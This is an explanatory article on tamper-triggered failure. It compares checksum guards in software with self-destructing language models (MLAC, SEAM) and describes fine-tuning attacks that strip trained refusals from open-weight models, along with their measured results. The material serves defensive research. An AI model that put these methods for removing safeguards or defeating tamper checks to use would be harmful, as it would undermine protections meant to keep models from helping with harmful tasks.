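# Runtime integrity checks and self-destructing models: two ways to make tampering cause failure

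## What someone who holds a copy can do to a program or a model

Tamper-triggered failure protects software and AI models by making a copy stop being useful once someone alters it. Developers use it when their product will run on other people's computers, where they can't monitor or recall it. In software, it usually relies on guards, which are small pieces of code inside a program that check other code in it and act if that code has changed. *Software Protection* (Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues, 2011) lists several ways a program can react, such as refusing to run or continuing to run but producing wrong results. The AI version is the self-destructing model, which its developer trains so that further training for harmful purposes destroys its general ability, without any checking code. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced the name in *Self-Destructing Models*, but they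 aimed only to block the harmful task, not to destroy the model's general ability.

### The holder

Guards and self-destructing models face the same opponent, a holder, who has a full copy of a program or of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and can change, run and copy it without supervision. Most computer security assumes that the people operating a computer are trustworthy and that attackers come from outside. This assumption fails in a man-at-the-end attack, where the attacker owns the machine and can examine and modify everything on it. Falcarin and colleagues, who describe this kind of attack, expect that no software, however well protected, will withstand it for long.

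A large part of the holder's advantage comes from being able to make copies. A cash machine may keep a bank card after a few wrong PINs, so a thief gets only a few guesses, but a holder who ruins one copy of a program or a model can delete it and start again from the original. The name "self-destructing" is slightly misleading, because only the copy in use is destroyed. The protection has to withstand every attempt, because a holder who succeeds once can pass the result to others. *Protecting Software Code By Guards* (Chang and Atallah, 2001) describes this in software piracy, where crackers disable a program's copy protection and distribute the modified version, so most of the people who use it never have to crack anything.

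The holder of a copy also has the advantage of acting last. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, point out that a model's defender can act only once, before releasing the weights. After that, the attacker makes every change and decides when to stop training. The defender could train the protection for longer, but the attacker decides how much to train after seeing the finished weights, so they argue that no defender can win by outlasting the attacker.

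The defender also cannot recall a bad release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and outside evaluators found that it encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could do so because users reached the model only through its servers. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with more than 3 million downloads a month. Developers of open models accept this. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which explains how the company decided to publish two of its models, calls release irreversible. Developers also do not always choose who gets a copy. Henderson and colleagues cite Meta's Llama, which leaked online although Meta had restricted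 access.

If a program needs the seller's server to work, the seller can keep sending it new protection through that server. Falcarin and colleagues describe a tool that does this by frequently replacing the program's code. Publishers of model weights can't do the same, because a downloaded model doesn't need a server to run.

Researchers in both fields have settled for making the holder's task harder. Chang and Atallah concede that a cracker with enough time could study a program and rewrite it from scratch, but many sellers only want protection to last while a new product earns most of its money. Henderson and colleagues aim to make a protected model so hard to adapt that an adversary would rather train a new one. The software goal is probably easier to accept because the protection is only needed for a limited time, whereas a model that can help with something dangerous can still do so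 after its sales have peaked.

### Patching a program

A program file is a series of numbers that a processor reads as instructions. The processor carries them out in order, except where a branch instruction sends it elsewhere if some condition holds. Patching a program means overwriting some of these instructions.

In a simple example from University of Edinburgh course slides, a program compares today's date with 17 August and stops if that day has passed. Someone who holds a copy can replace the comparison with the constant "false", and the program will keep running after that date. More elaborate checks can be just as easy to defeat. Chang and Atallah describe a registration scheme that takes the user through many steps, asks for a serial number and compares it in a disguised way with the true one. A single branch instruction at the end decides whether the user may continue, so changing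 that instruction defeats the entire scheme.

Finding the right instruction may take skill and patience, but once the holder has found it, the edit is small and exact, and the rest of the program works as before. Guards are meant to make the program fail after such an edit.

### Fine-tuning a model

Unlike a program's code, a model's weights are large tables of numbers. A separate program runs a language model by multiplying the input by these tables, one layer after another, until it arrives at a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the leading models have more than a trillion weights.

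A model's numbers can be stored in a file that has no way to check for tampering. In the common format described on PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, the file consists of a short header and raw numbers, with no executable content. According to the documentation on Docs.rs, the first eight bytes give the length of the header, which lists each table's name, number type, shape and position, and the data follows the header. A developer could put checking code into the program that runs the model, but the holder can edit that program or use another one. Henderson and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that came with a filter to replace offensive pictures with a blank image. Users could remove the filter by deleting a few lines of code.

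Refusals are harder to locate than a filter, because developers train chat models to turn down harmful requests, which adjusts the weights without adding any line of code that reads "refuse". A holder who wants to change this behavior therefore usually fine-tunes the model, meaning they train it further. Other kinds of modification exist, but Casper and colleagues note that research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning.

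Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word in a set of example texts. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 1%, the loss on that word is about 4.6, and at 50% it is about 0.7. Training also requires the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest. Each training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. The person doing the training picks a number called the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move.

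A toy model with a single weight *w* shows one step in full. The model multiplies its input by *w*. For the input 2 the right output is 10, and *w* starts at 3, so the model outputs 6. Let the loss be the square of the error, which gives (6 − 10)² = 16. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. It is negative, so raising *w* lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the step is

new *w* = 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8

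The model now outputs 7.6, and the loss has dropped from 16 to 5.76. Another step brings *w* to 4.28 and the loss to about 2.1. A larger learning rate of 0.3 would have far overshot the ideal value of 5 on the first step, moving *w* from 3 to 7.8 and raising the loss to about 31. Fine-tuning a language model repeats this calculation for billions of weights at once, over hundreds or thousands of steps.

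Updating every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, and most people who fine-tune now have a cheaper option. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If *W* is one of the model's tables, LoRA replaces it with

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow table, *A* is a short, wide one, and their product has the same shape as *W*. (In practice a fixed scaling factor multiplies the product.) The saving is easy to work out. A square table with 12,288 rows and columns, the size that Hu and colleagues give for GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. If *B* has one column and *A* one row, the two together hold 24,576. Hu and colleagues found that one or two columns can be enough. For GPT-3 as a whole, with its 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the count of numbers in training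 by a factor of up to 10,000 and shrank the file to save for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Thinking Machines found that LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It falls behind when the data exceed what the small tables can absorb, and in some settings also when each training step uses a large batch of examples. After training, the user can add *BA* into *W* to get an ordinary set of weights of the usual size. LoRA appeals to a holder because the original stays intact, each attempt produces only a small file, and a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time. Casper and colleagues estimate that even against a model that withstands thousands of training steps, an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are less sure how much of an obstacle getting suitable training data is.

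### What counts as a successful attack

Zloczower and colleagues write that a holder who fine-tunes a model for harm wants it to comply with harmful requests and to keep its general capability. The holder needs both because a model that answers every dangerous question with gibberish is useless.

They attach a loss to each condition. Harmful loss is the average prediction loss on harmful requests paired with responses that fulfill them, so a low value means that the model fits harmful answers closely. Capability loss is the same average on tasks that test general ability. The holder needs both to be low at the end of training. A defender can therefore stop the attack by keeping harmful loss high, which Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring, or by letting it fall while making capability loss rise, as a self-destructing model is meant to do. This makes a falling harmful loss weak evidence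 that an attack has worked, and an experiment that reports only harmfulness may miss the failure that the defender built in.

Someone cracking a program is in much the same position, because they need the copy to run properly without the seller's permission. In both cases the developer has a rule to enforce, such as the expiry date or the trained refusal, and has added a protection that makes the rule harder to change.

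### Stripping and routing around

A holder can strip such a protection or route around it. Stripping it means disabling the protection itself, so that the object can then be altered freely. For example, a burglar who cuts the wire to an alarm's siren can then open any door in the house. Routing around a protection means reaching the forbidden result through a change or use that never triggers it. A burglar does this by climbing in through a skylight that has no sensor, and the alarm stays armed.

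Stripping is the familiar method in software. Bryant, Atallah and Stytz (2004) say in *A Survey of Anti-Tamper Technologies* that cracking usually requires disabling one or more of the features that enforce a policy. Deleting Stable Diffusion's filter was also stripping. Chang and Atallah concede that a patient cracker could rewrite the whole program. This is a way of routing around the guards, because the new program does the same job without running them.

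Once a holder strips the protection, they can make any later change without having to get past it again, whereas routing around it gives them one result and they may have to find a new path for the next. But a holder who wants only one result has no reason to care whether the protection is still in place, so a protection that nobody can strip may still be of little use.

### Which protection is better off

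A guard relies on a detector, a separate part that reads the protected object and produces a result that depends on whether someone has altered it. Someone who holds a copy can search for the detector and patch it out like any other code. A self-destructing model has no separate detector, and any failure comes from the same weights that give the model its abilities. This difference alone doesn't settle whether the model is better or worse protected than the program.

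Researchers on self-destructing models rarely discuss software guards, so comparisons of how well the two resist tampering are mostly interpretations of the evidence. A self-destructing model may be harder to defeat because it has no separate detector to cut out, and trying to remove the failure risks damaging the model's useful abilities. Alternatively, it may be easier to defeat because nothing in it checks for changes in general, so the holder can choose a kind of training that the developer did not prepare for. Or the two mechanisms may differ only in degree, each adding work for a holder who can still get through with enough time and skill.

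The choice among these answers depends on which changes to a program or a model trigger the failure, and on whether the failure still occurs when the holder trains for longer or tries again.

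## How checksum guards make altered software fail

If a cracker can defeat a registration scheme by changing one branch instruction, the scheme has what Chang and Atallah call a single point of failure. The developer could add code that checks whether the branch is intact, but if that code also ends in a branch, the cracker only has to change two instructions instead of one.

In 2001 Chang and Atallah proposed spreading many small guards through the program to protect the branch and each other. Their sample guard does not end in a decision that a cracker could reverse.

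### The three jobs of a guard

A checksum guard reads part of the program as data, checks whether the code still matches what the developer shipped, and makes the program fail if it doesn't.

Because instructions are numbers, a guard can load one and do arithmetic with it instead of executing it. The arithmetic produces a checksum, a number that most changes to the data would alter.

A guard compares the checksum it calculates with an expected value. The developer can't know that value while writing the program, because the instructions being checked exist only after a compiler has produced them. *VirtSC* (Ahmadvand, Below and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual solution, which is to leave placeholders in the program and fill in the checksums after compilation. Even a legitimate update to the checked code would then set off the guard unless the developer recalculated the checksums. Chang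 and Atallah wrote a tool that automates this work by inserting guards and their checksums into a finished Windows program, following a script that lists which guards should protect which code.

A guard could halt an altered program immediately, but Chang and Atallah prefer a later crash that is hard to trace back to the guard.

The simplest guard would add up the code, compare the total with the stored checksum, and stop the program if they differ. But the comparison would end in a branch, which a cracker could overwrite as in the registration scheme.

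### A guard without a yes-or-no check

Chang and Atallah's sample guard has no such comparison. It works directly on the frame pointer, which holds the memory address that the current function uses to find its local variables. The guard does the following:

1. Subtract the stored checksum from the frame pointer.
2. Go to the first word (four bytes) of the protected code.
3. Read the word as a number and add it to the frame pointer.
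4. Move to the next word and repeat step 3 until the end of the protected code.

Suppose the protected code consists of the words 5, 7 and 9, so that the checksum is 21, and the frame pointer starts at 1,000. If nobody has altered the code, the guard leaves the pointer as it was:

1,000 − 21 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 1,000

If a cracker has changed the 7 to an 8, the pointer is off by one:

1,000 − 21 + 5 + 8 + 9 = 1,001

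The function now accesses each of its variables one byte away from the variable's actual location. It may compute with wrong values until it uses one of them as an address and the program crashes. Real instruction words can have values in the billions, so a real edit would often move the pointer much further and crash the program sooner. Either way, the crash happens in ordinary code after the guard has finished.

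The guard's only conditional branch ends the loop when it reaches the last word. The guard never tests whether the code has changed and carries out the same steps on intact and altered code, so a cracker can't defeat it by reversing such a test.

Crackers can still delete the guard. On intact code, the guard adds back exactly what it subtracted, so the program runs just as well without it. Guards therefore need to be hard to find, but *SIP Shaker* (2019) notes that programs don't usually read their own code, so doing this can give a guard away.

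One remedy is to make the program depend on the guard's arithmetic. The patent *Guards for application in software tamperproofing* (Chang, Atallah and Rice, 2007) gives the example of a program that has to add 1 to a counter. The developer replaces the 1 with the protected instruction, read as a number, minus a stored constant that is one smaller. If the instruction is 7, the constant is 6 and the counter goes up by 1. If a cracker changes the instruction to 8, the counter goes up by 2, and the error spreads to whatever uses the counter. Deleting the subtraction would break the counter too. To remove the guard without breaking the program, a cracker has to work out that the expression always equaled 1 and put the 1 back, which is easy in this example but harder if the developer has mixed several checksums into a long formula.

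Repair guards can create a similar dependence. In Chang and Atallah's version, a repair guard overwrites altered code with a clean copy from elsewhere in the program before the change can take effect. Chang and colleagues extend this by having the developer deliberately damage some of the code before shipping it. The guard restores the working version each time the program runs, so a cracker who removes the guard is left with damaged code.

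### Changes that a sum misses

A plain sum doesn't catch every change. Replacing 5, 7 and 9 with 6, 6 and 9 still gives 21, and so does swapping the 5 and the 7. A cracker who knows which code the guard covers can make the edit they want and then restore the total by adjusting another word that the program doesn't need.

Chang and colleagues mention a stronger kind of checksum, the cryptographic hash function, for which nobody should be able to find a second piece of code with the same result. But they also advise keeping each guard simple, because a complicated one is easier to spot, and relying on the number of guards for strength. Ahmadvand and colleagues similarly combine the bytes with XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, because it is fast and common in ordinary programs. XOR also misses changes that cancel out.

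In *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, Morse and Kozsik (2026) propose a checksum routine that rewrites itself as it runs. The result of each step determines which arithmetic operation the routine applies to the next word, so each word's effect depends on the words before it. This should make it harder to find changes whose effects on the checksum cancel out, though they don't claim cryptographic strength and rely partly on timing the check. Their basic version ran about 7.9 times slower than an equivalent routine that didn't rewrite itself, but a more careful layout reduced the slowdown substantially.

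Even a perfect checksum covers only the bytes it reads, at the moment it reads them. Morse and Kozsik say that theirs won't detect code injected elsewhere, or an edit undone before the next check. Checksums also work only if the bytes a guard reads are the ones the processor executes, and a holder who controls the operating system can make them differ. Some other designs, such as oblivious hashing, check the values a program computes as it runs, rather than its stored code.

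### Delaying the failure

*Delayed and Controlled Failures in Tamper-Resistant Software* (Tan, Chen and Jakubowski, 2006) argues that developers had put most of their effort into hiding the detection code and too little into the response to tampering. According to the paper, many successful attacks on commercial protections began with a crude response.

Their example of a crude response is a guard that divides by zero as soon as it detects tampering. The program crashes immediately, and a debugger (a tool for pausing and inspecting a running program) shows the cracker where it crashed, which is right next to the check. The cracker may not even need to run the program, because deliberate division by zero is so rare that they can search the code for it.

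Tan and colleagues instead damage a global pointer, a variable that holds a memory address and can be used by many parts of the program. The program runs normally until another function tries to use the address, then crashes. To a cracker, this looks like an ordinary bug of a kind that is notoriously hard to track down, even with the source code.

A debugger can list the functions still in progress when a program crashes, so Tan and colleagues never damage the pointer in a function that could be on that list. They also run the program beforehand to measure how much time usually passes between one function and another, and choose functions that run long before the pointer is next used. They tested this on Winboard, a chess program with 27,000 lines of code, by planting the damage in 800 functions and measuring how long each took to cause a crash. The delays differed by several orders of magnitude.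 With well-chosen functions, the program ran for seconds after the damage and made roughly 10,000 function calls before it crashed.

A delay of a few seconds will hardly slow a cracker. The 10,000 calls are probably the more useful result because they separate the crash from its cause. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers could create longer delays by putting the damage in a function that runs only about once an hour. They imagine a cracker who has to wait a day to learn whether each edit has worked. But a cracker can shorten the overall wait by testing different edits on many copies at once.

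The damage can make a program malfunction gradually instead of crashing. Tan and colleagues mention a game in which the player's movements and aim become more and more erratic. This is harder to trace than a crash because there is no single moment of failure, but it is less predictable, and a cracker may accept a program that works slightly badly.

The pointer must stay intact in an unaltered program, so Tan and colleagues' code damages it only if a separate check has detected tampering. The delay hides the cause of the crash better than the sample guard does, but the check brings back the yes-or-no decision that the sample guard avoids.

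### Guards that protect other guards

A cracker who finds a lone guard can remove it. To prevent this, the developer can have a second guard check the first. *Method and system for tamperproofing software* (Atallah and Chang, 2010), a patent that continues a 1999 application, describes a chain of three guards. Guard A checks guard B, B checks guard C, and C checks the protected code, such as the registration branch. The cracker has to disable C before changing the branch, but B's checksum includes C's instructions, so disabling C makes that checksum wrong and the program fails. Disabling B makes A's checksum wrong in the same way.

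Chang and colleagues point out that a cracker who finds A can disable it freely, because nothing checks it, and can find B by reading A's instructions to see which part of the program A checks. The cracker can then work down the chain.

The developer can remove this weak point by having C also check A, which turns the chain into a cycle. Chang and Atallah say that defeating a cycle requires disabling all of its guards at the same time. They recommend linking guards so that following the checks from any guard eventually leads to every other one. Their networks can also mix guards that check code with guards that repair it. In one example, five guards protect two regions of a program. One guard repairs the first region before it runs, two others then check that region, and a fourth repairs one of those two checking guards beforehand.

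Checksums are difficult to store when guards check each other in a cycle. In the smallest cycle, guard A contains B's checksum and guard B contains A's. Writing A's checksum into B changes B, so the checksum stored in A is now wrong, and correcting it changes A. The solution is to keep at least one of the stored values outside the code that the guards check, but then a cracker could alter a guard, calculate its new checksum and overwrite the unprotected value to match.

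Chang and Atallah wrote in 2001 that they had solved this problem but had no room to explain how. The solution that Chang and colleagues give in their patent resembles public-key encryption. The developer chooses two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and a third number, *a*. The guard contains *a* and the product *pq*, but *p* and *q* appear nowhere in the program. If *C* is the correct checksum of the code under protection, the developer finds a number *C*′ such that *C* × *C*′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). They then store

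*R* = (*a* to the power *C*′) mod *pq*

where "mod" means the remainder after division. When the program runs, the guard calculates the current checksum *X* and raises *R* to the power *X*. If the code is intact, the result mod *pq* is *a*.

This works with the checksum of 21 from the earlier example. Let *p* be 3, *q* be 17 and *a* be 2, so that *pq* is 51 and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is 32. Then *C*′ is 29, because 21 × 29 = 609, which is 1 more than 19 × 32. The stored value *R* is 2²⁹ mod 51, which is 32. On intact code the guard gets

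32²¹ mod 51 = 2

which matches *a*. If an edit raises the checksum to 22, it gets

32²² mod 51 = 13

and the program fails. To make an altered guard pass, the cracker would need a new *R*, and calculating it requires *p* and *q*. Anyone can split 51 into 3 and 17, but with large enough primes this becomes impractical. The cracker can't simply replace *a* or *pq* either, because these are inside a guard that another guard checks.

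Atallah and Chang advised against arranging guards in a cycle because each guard contains the location of the code it checks, so a cracker who found one guard could follow the cycle to all the others. A chain also reveals locations, but only in one direction. The later designs use cycles despite this leak because a cycle leaves no guard unprotected.

Guards act only while the program is running, so a cracker can take as long as they like to disable them all in the file before running it again. Finding all the guards is harder, because the cracker can't confirm partial progress. If one guard in a cycle is still active, the program will still fail when that guard runs, and the crash may look the same as the previous one.

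### What guards cost

Chang and Atallah installed 307 guards in one program to show how densely a program can hold them. They also counted how many would fit into three other programs without making the files larger, since Windows program files often have some unused space. The guards averaged fewer than 80 bytes each.

They then timed the programs on a 600 MHz Pentium III, with randomly placed guards that each checked 80 bytes of code. In one set of tests, a guard ran every time the program reached it, and in the other, it ran at most once.

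| Program | Guards that fit | Guards in the largest timed version | Guards that ran | Added time, unlimited runs | Added time, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (compresses files) | 25 | 25 | 13 (52%) | 21.7% | 4.1% |
| disasm (turns machine code into readable instructions) | 70 | 70 | 50 (71%) | 32.2% | 4.9% |
| avi2mpg (converts video) | 144 | 136 | 12 (9%) | 5.7% | 0.7% |

The slowdown depends more on where the guards are than on how many there are. With 56 guards, disasm took 5.7% longer than without any, but with 70 it took 32.2% longer, although only nine more guards were running. At least one of the new ones was probably in a loop that the program repeats many times. Letting each guard run only once avoids most of the slowdown, but it lets a cracker wait until the check is over before altering the program in memory.

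In a typical run of avi2mpg, the program never reached 124 of the 136 guards, so an edit to code that only those guards check would have no consequences in that run. The guards might still catch the edit later. A cracker might test an edited copy on one video and find that it works, but the copy could crash when someone else uses a different feature. Chang and Atallah placed the guards randomly to make the programs easier to compare, and a developer who put them near the sensitive code would probably do better.

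The overhead was also low because the guards checked so little. Even if no two of avi2mpg's 136 guards overlapped, they covered less than 11 kilobytes of a 380-kilobyte file, or under 3%. But when Ahmadvand and colleagues tested 25 programs, guards covering all of the code added 43% to the running time on average. Disguising the code so that crackers couldn't easily find the guards slowed the programs much further. The researchers consider the slowdown tolerable for programs that don't use the processor heavily, or when the developer protects only a small part, such as a license check.

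Chang and Atallah measured how guards affect a program's size and speed, but they did not have anyone try to crack the protected programs. They based their belief that guards are much easier to install than to remove on the design and their experience with it.

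## How a model is trained to fail under harmful fine-tuning

A model's weights contain no instructions, so a developer can't put a guard in them and can only choose their values. A self-destructing model needs values at which it works well as released but gets worse once someone trains it on harmful examples. In most methods, the developer looks for such values by calculating, during training, what an attacker's training would do to the model.

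### Blocking a task

Henderson and colleagues began this line of research in 2023 with a problem they called task blocking. An attacker wants to adapt a pretrained model to a harmful task and tries many training procedures to find the one that works best. The developer wants the attacker to gain nothing by starting from that model. Henderson and colleagues measure the gain by comparing the model with one whose weights are random:

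head start = best score from the pretrained model − best score from the random model

The pretrained model and the randomly initialized one get the same number of training examples and the same budget for trying out settings. If the attacker reaches 85% accuracy from the pretrained model and 60% from the random one, the head start is 25 points. A perfectly blocked model would have a head start of zero or less, averaged over different amounts of data. Even a random model may learn the task with plenty of data, so Henderson and colleagues also define a head start in computing time. They tested only the version for scarce data.

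Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), uses meta-learning, which means training a model for how it will respond to later training. Researchers had mostly used meta-learning to find starting weights from which a model picks up new tasks quickly. MLAC looks for weights from which the model learns the harmful task badly. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the harmful task for *K* steps, as an attacker would.
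2. Measure the copy's loss on the harmful task after each of those steps, and take the average.
3. Measure the original model's loss on a task that it should still do well.
4. Adjust the original weights to raise the average from step 2 and lower the loss from step 3.

In one line, the developer minimizes

desired-task loss − average harmful-task loss over the *K* simulated steps

MLAC also improves the simulated attacker by training its learning rate and the final layer that turns the model's internal numbers into an answer, so that the developer doesn't prepare for a weak attacker.

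When the harmful task has only two possible answers, raising its loss as far as possible can produce a model that is wrong every time. An attacker can then reverse the model's answers and be right every time. Henderson and colleagues therefore apply the best simple correction to the copy's answers before they measure its loss. With this correction, the developer gains nothing from a model that is reliably wrong and has to aim for one that can only guess.

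MLAC was tested on a collection of professional biographies. The desired task was to identify a person's profession, and the harmful task was to identify their gender, as a stand-in for a government's search of text for members of a minority. In the original biographies, a randomly initialized model could learn to recognize gender with over 90% accuracy from 10 examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage for MLAC to remove. Replacing every pronoun with "they" or "their" made the task hard enough for pretraining to help.

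MLAC trained BERT-tiny, a very small language model, for 50,000 rounds. An attacker then got 50 attempts to find good fine-tuning settings and could judge each attempt on the full evaluation data, which is more help than a real attacker with few examples would have. Henderson and colleagues repeated this search six times. At every amount of data tested, the attacker did about as well with the blocked model as with a random one.

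Simulating the attack was essential. An older method, adversarial censoring, trains a model so that an extra layer can't predict gender from its internal numbers, without simulating fine-tuning. It had no apparent effect once the attacker fine-tuned the model. With 16 simulated steps, MLAC brought the attacker's score close to the random model's, even though the real attack could run for up to 1,000 steps. So the protection lasted well beyond the simulated steps, at least for this small model and a single pair of tasks.

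The blocked model could still learn to identify professions from a few examples, and did so better than the ordinary BERT-tiny. Henderson and colleagues point out that the comparison favors MLAC because its training had already included that task.

The MLAC paper describes the blocked weights as a point in the loss landscape where training on the harmful task gets stuck. An attacker could escape by resetting parts of the network, but would then lose some of the pretraining that made the model worth taking. A successful block leaves the model's other abilities intact, so MLAC is a form of anchoring.

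### Making harmful training do damage

In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) propose SEAM, a method that does aim to make the model collapse. They argue that earlier defenses made harmful fine-tuning harder but left the model trainable on harmful data, so an attacker could succeed with a higher learning rate or more examples. With SEAM, training that makes the model better at harmful answers also makes it worse at ordinary ones.

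The developer needs three sets of examples. Wang and colleagues used 4,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, the same requests with refusals written by GPT-4o, and 4,000 ordinary instructions with ordinary answers. The harmful examples come from BeaverTails, a public dataset that covers 14 categories of harm.

The central part of SEAM uses two gradients. Let *h* be the gradient of the loss on the harmful examples and *b* the gradient of the loss on the ordinary, or benign, ones. The self-destruction loss is the cosine of the angle between them:

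self-destruction loss = cos(*h*, *b*) = (*h* · *b*) / (|*h*| |*b*|)

where |*h*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Lowering this loss therefore turns the two gradients away from each other.

An attacker's training step subtracts a multiple of *h* from the weights. For a small step with learning rate η, the effects on the two losses are roughly

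change in harmful loss ≈ −η |*h*|²

change in benign loss ≈ −η |*h*| |*b*| cos(*h*, *b*)

The attacker takes the step because it always lowers the harmful loss. Whether the step raises or lowers the benign loss depends only on the sign of the cosine between the gradients of the two losses.

Take a model with just two weights, where *h* is (2, 0) and *b* is about (−0.5, 0.87). Their lengths are 2 and 1, and the cosine is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker's step changes the weights by (−0.2, 0). Multiplying each gradient by this change gives

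harmful loss: 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4

benign loss: −0.5 × (−0.2) = +0.1

The attacker has lowered the harmful loss by about 0.4 and raised the benign loss by about 0.1 without calculating *b*. If the cosine had been 0.5, the same step would have lowered the benign loss by 0.1 and made the model slightly better at ordinary tasks.

A rise of 0.1 would lower the probability of a correct word only from 50% to about 45%, but the damage adds up over many steps. If the gradients stayed as they are in the example, lowering the harmful loss by 4 would raise the benign loss by 1, and the probability would drop from 50% to about 18%.

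In a real model, the gradients change with every fine-tuning step, but SEAM's loss measures the angle between them only at the weights the developer is about to release. The formula can't guarantee that the gradients will still oppose each other after hundreds of steps, so the evidence that SEAM works has to come from experiments.

### The other two loss terms

An attacker who needs only a short run of training might finish before the damage becomes serious. SEAM therefore includes an unlearning loss, which makes the model worse at harmful answers before its release:

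unlearning loss = −(average loss on harmful requests with harmful answers)

Because of the minus sign, lowering this term raises the harmful loss. Suppose the attacker needs to bring harmful loss down to 1. At the rate in the example, benign loss would rise by 0.25 if harmful loss started at 2, and by 1 if it started at 5.

Harmful loss has no upper limit, so the developer could go on raising it until the whole model was ruined. Wang and colleagues use a logarithm of the loss in this term, which makes each further increase count for less. They also add a refusal loss:

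refusal loss = average loss on harmful requests with refusals

This term trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which gives it a coherent response to replace the answers it is unlearning. Wang and colleagues found that training on refusals alone preserved the model's general ability better than including the ordinary examples that some earlier methods use.

The developer minimizes the sum

total loss = unlearning loss + α × refusal loss + β × self-destruction loss

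with α set to 1 and β to 0.01. In the main experiments the training ran for 500 steps.

### Estimating how the gradients turn

To minimize the total loss, the developer needs its gradient. This is routine for the unlearning and refusal losses. The self-destruction loss is harder because it is itself computed from the gradients *h* and *b*, so the developer has to know how they would change if the weights moved. That change is described by the curvature of the losses they come from. The full table of a loss's curvature, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 49 quintillion numbers for a model with 7 billion weights.

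Wang and colleagues can avoid building this table because they need the curvature in only one direction for each gradient. They calculate the gradient at the current weights, move the weights a tiny distance ε in that direction, calculate the gradient again, and divide the difference by ε.

The one-weight model from earlier, which multiplies 2 by *w* and should output 10, shows why this works. Its gradient is 8*w* − 40, which is −16 at *w* = 3 and −15.992 at *w* = 3.001. Dividing the difference, 0.008, by 0.001 gives 8, which is exactly how fast the gradient changes with *w*.

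For a full model, write *w* for all the weights together. The estimate is

gradient of cos(*h*, *b*) ≈ (1/ε) × [ (*h*(*w* + ε*d*) − *h*(*w*)) / |*h*| + (*b*(*w* + ε*e*) − *b*(*w*)) / |*b*| ]

*d* is the part of the benign gradient at right angles to the harmful one, after both are scaled to length 1. Swapping the two gradients gives *e*. Computing this term then takes four gradient calculations per training step and avoids a table too large for any computer to hold.

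Wang and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to ε. But if ε is too small, the two gradients are nearly identical and rounding errors outweigh the difference. When they trained models with the self-destruction loss alone, an ε of 0.000001, or of 0.01 and above, either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the collapse. They chose 0.001. Even with this shortcut, the self-destruction loss roughly triples SEAM's training time, although the developer has to do this training only once.

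### What happened to Llama-2-7B

Wang and colleagues ran their main experiment on Llama-2-7B, a chat model that Meta released in 2023. They measured harmfulness by giving the model harmful requests and having a classifier rate its responses. They measured general capability by averaging its scores on four standard multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Most give four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

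Before any attack, SEAM had little effect on the model's performance. Its capability was 50.8%, compared with 51.6% for the undefended model, and both had a harmfulness score of 5.0%. Fine-tuning it for several harmless tasks also worked about as well as it did without SEAM.

The attack consisted of one pass over 1,000 harmful examples that SEAM had not used in training. Wang and colleagues varied its strength by changing the learning rate, and the strongest attack used ten times the rate of the weakest. They repeated each attack 20 times with different random choices. The table gives the average scores in percent.

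| Learning rate, relative to the weakest attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: capability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2.5 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The undefended model became harmful and lost almost no capability, which is what an attacker wants. The model with SEAM never became harmful. Under the weaker attacks, it lost some capability but still refused harmful requests, and in sample responses from the attack at 2.5 times the lowest rate, it refused in fluent English. At five times the lowest rate, it was too damaged to give harmful answers. Its responses were strings of "to", "the", "a" and punctuation marks, and its capability was close to random guessing.

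A harmfulness score near zero therefore means something different in the last two rows, where the model can no longer write a sentence. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the responses. It rated at most 2% of the defended model's answers harmful at any strength, compared with 45% to 77% for the undefended model.

The same attacks were also run against six other defenses. Under the stronger attacks, most models with these defenses became much more harmful and kept their general capability. This supports the argument that earlier defenses mainly made attacks harder.

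Wang and colleagues then tested 11 attacks, including some that used larger datasets, LoRA or a different training algorithm. They counted the model as compromised if its harmfulness was above 10% while its capability was above 30%. This is a demanding standard for a defense, because 30% is only slightly better than guessing. None of the 11 attacks compromised Llama-2-7B. The team also reports that SEAM withstood most of the attackers who adapted to it.

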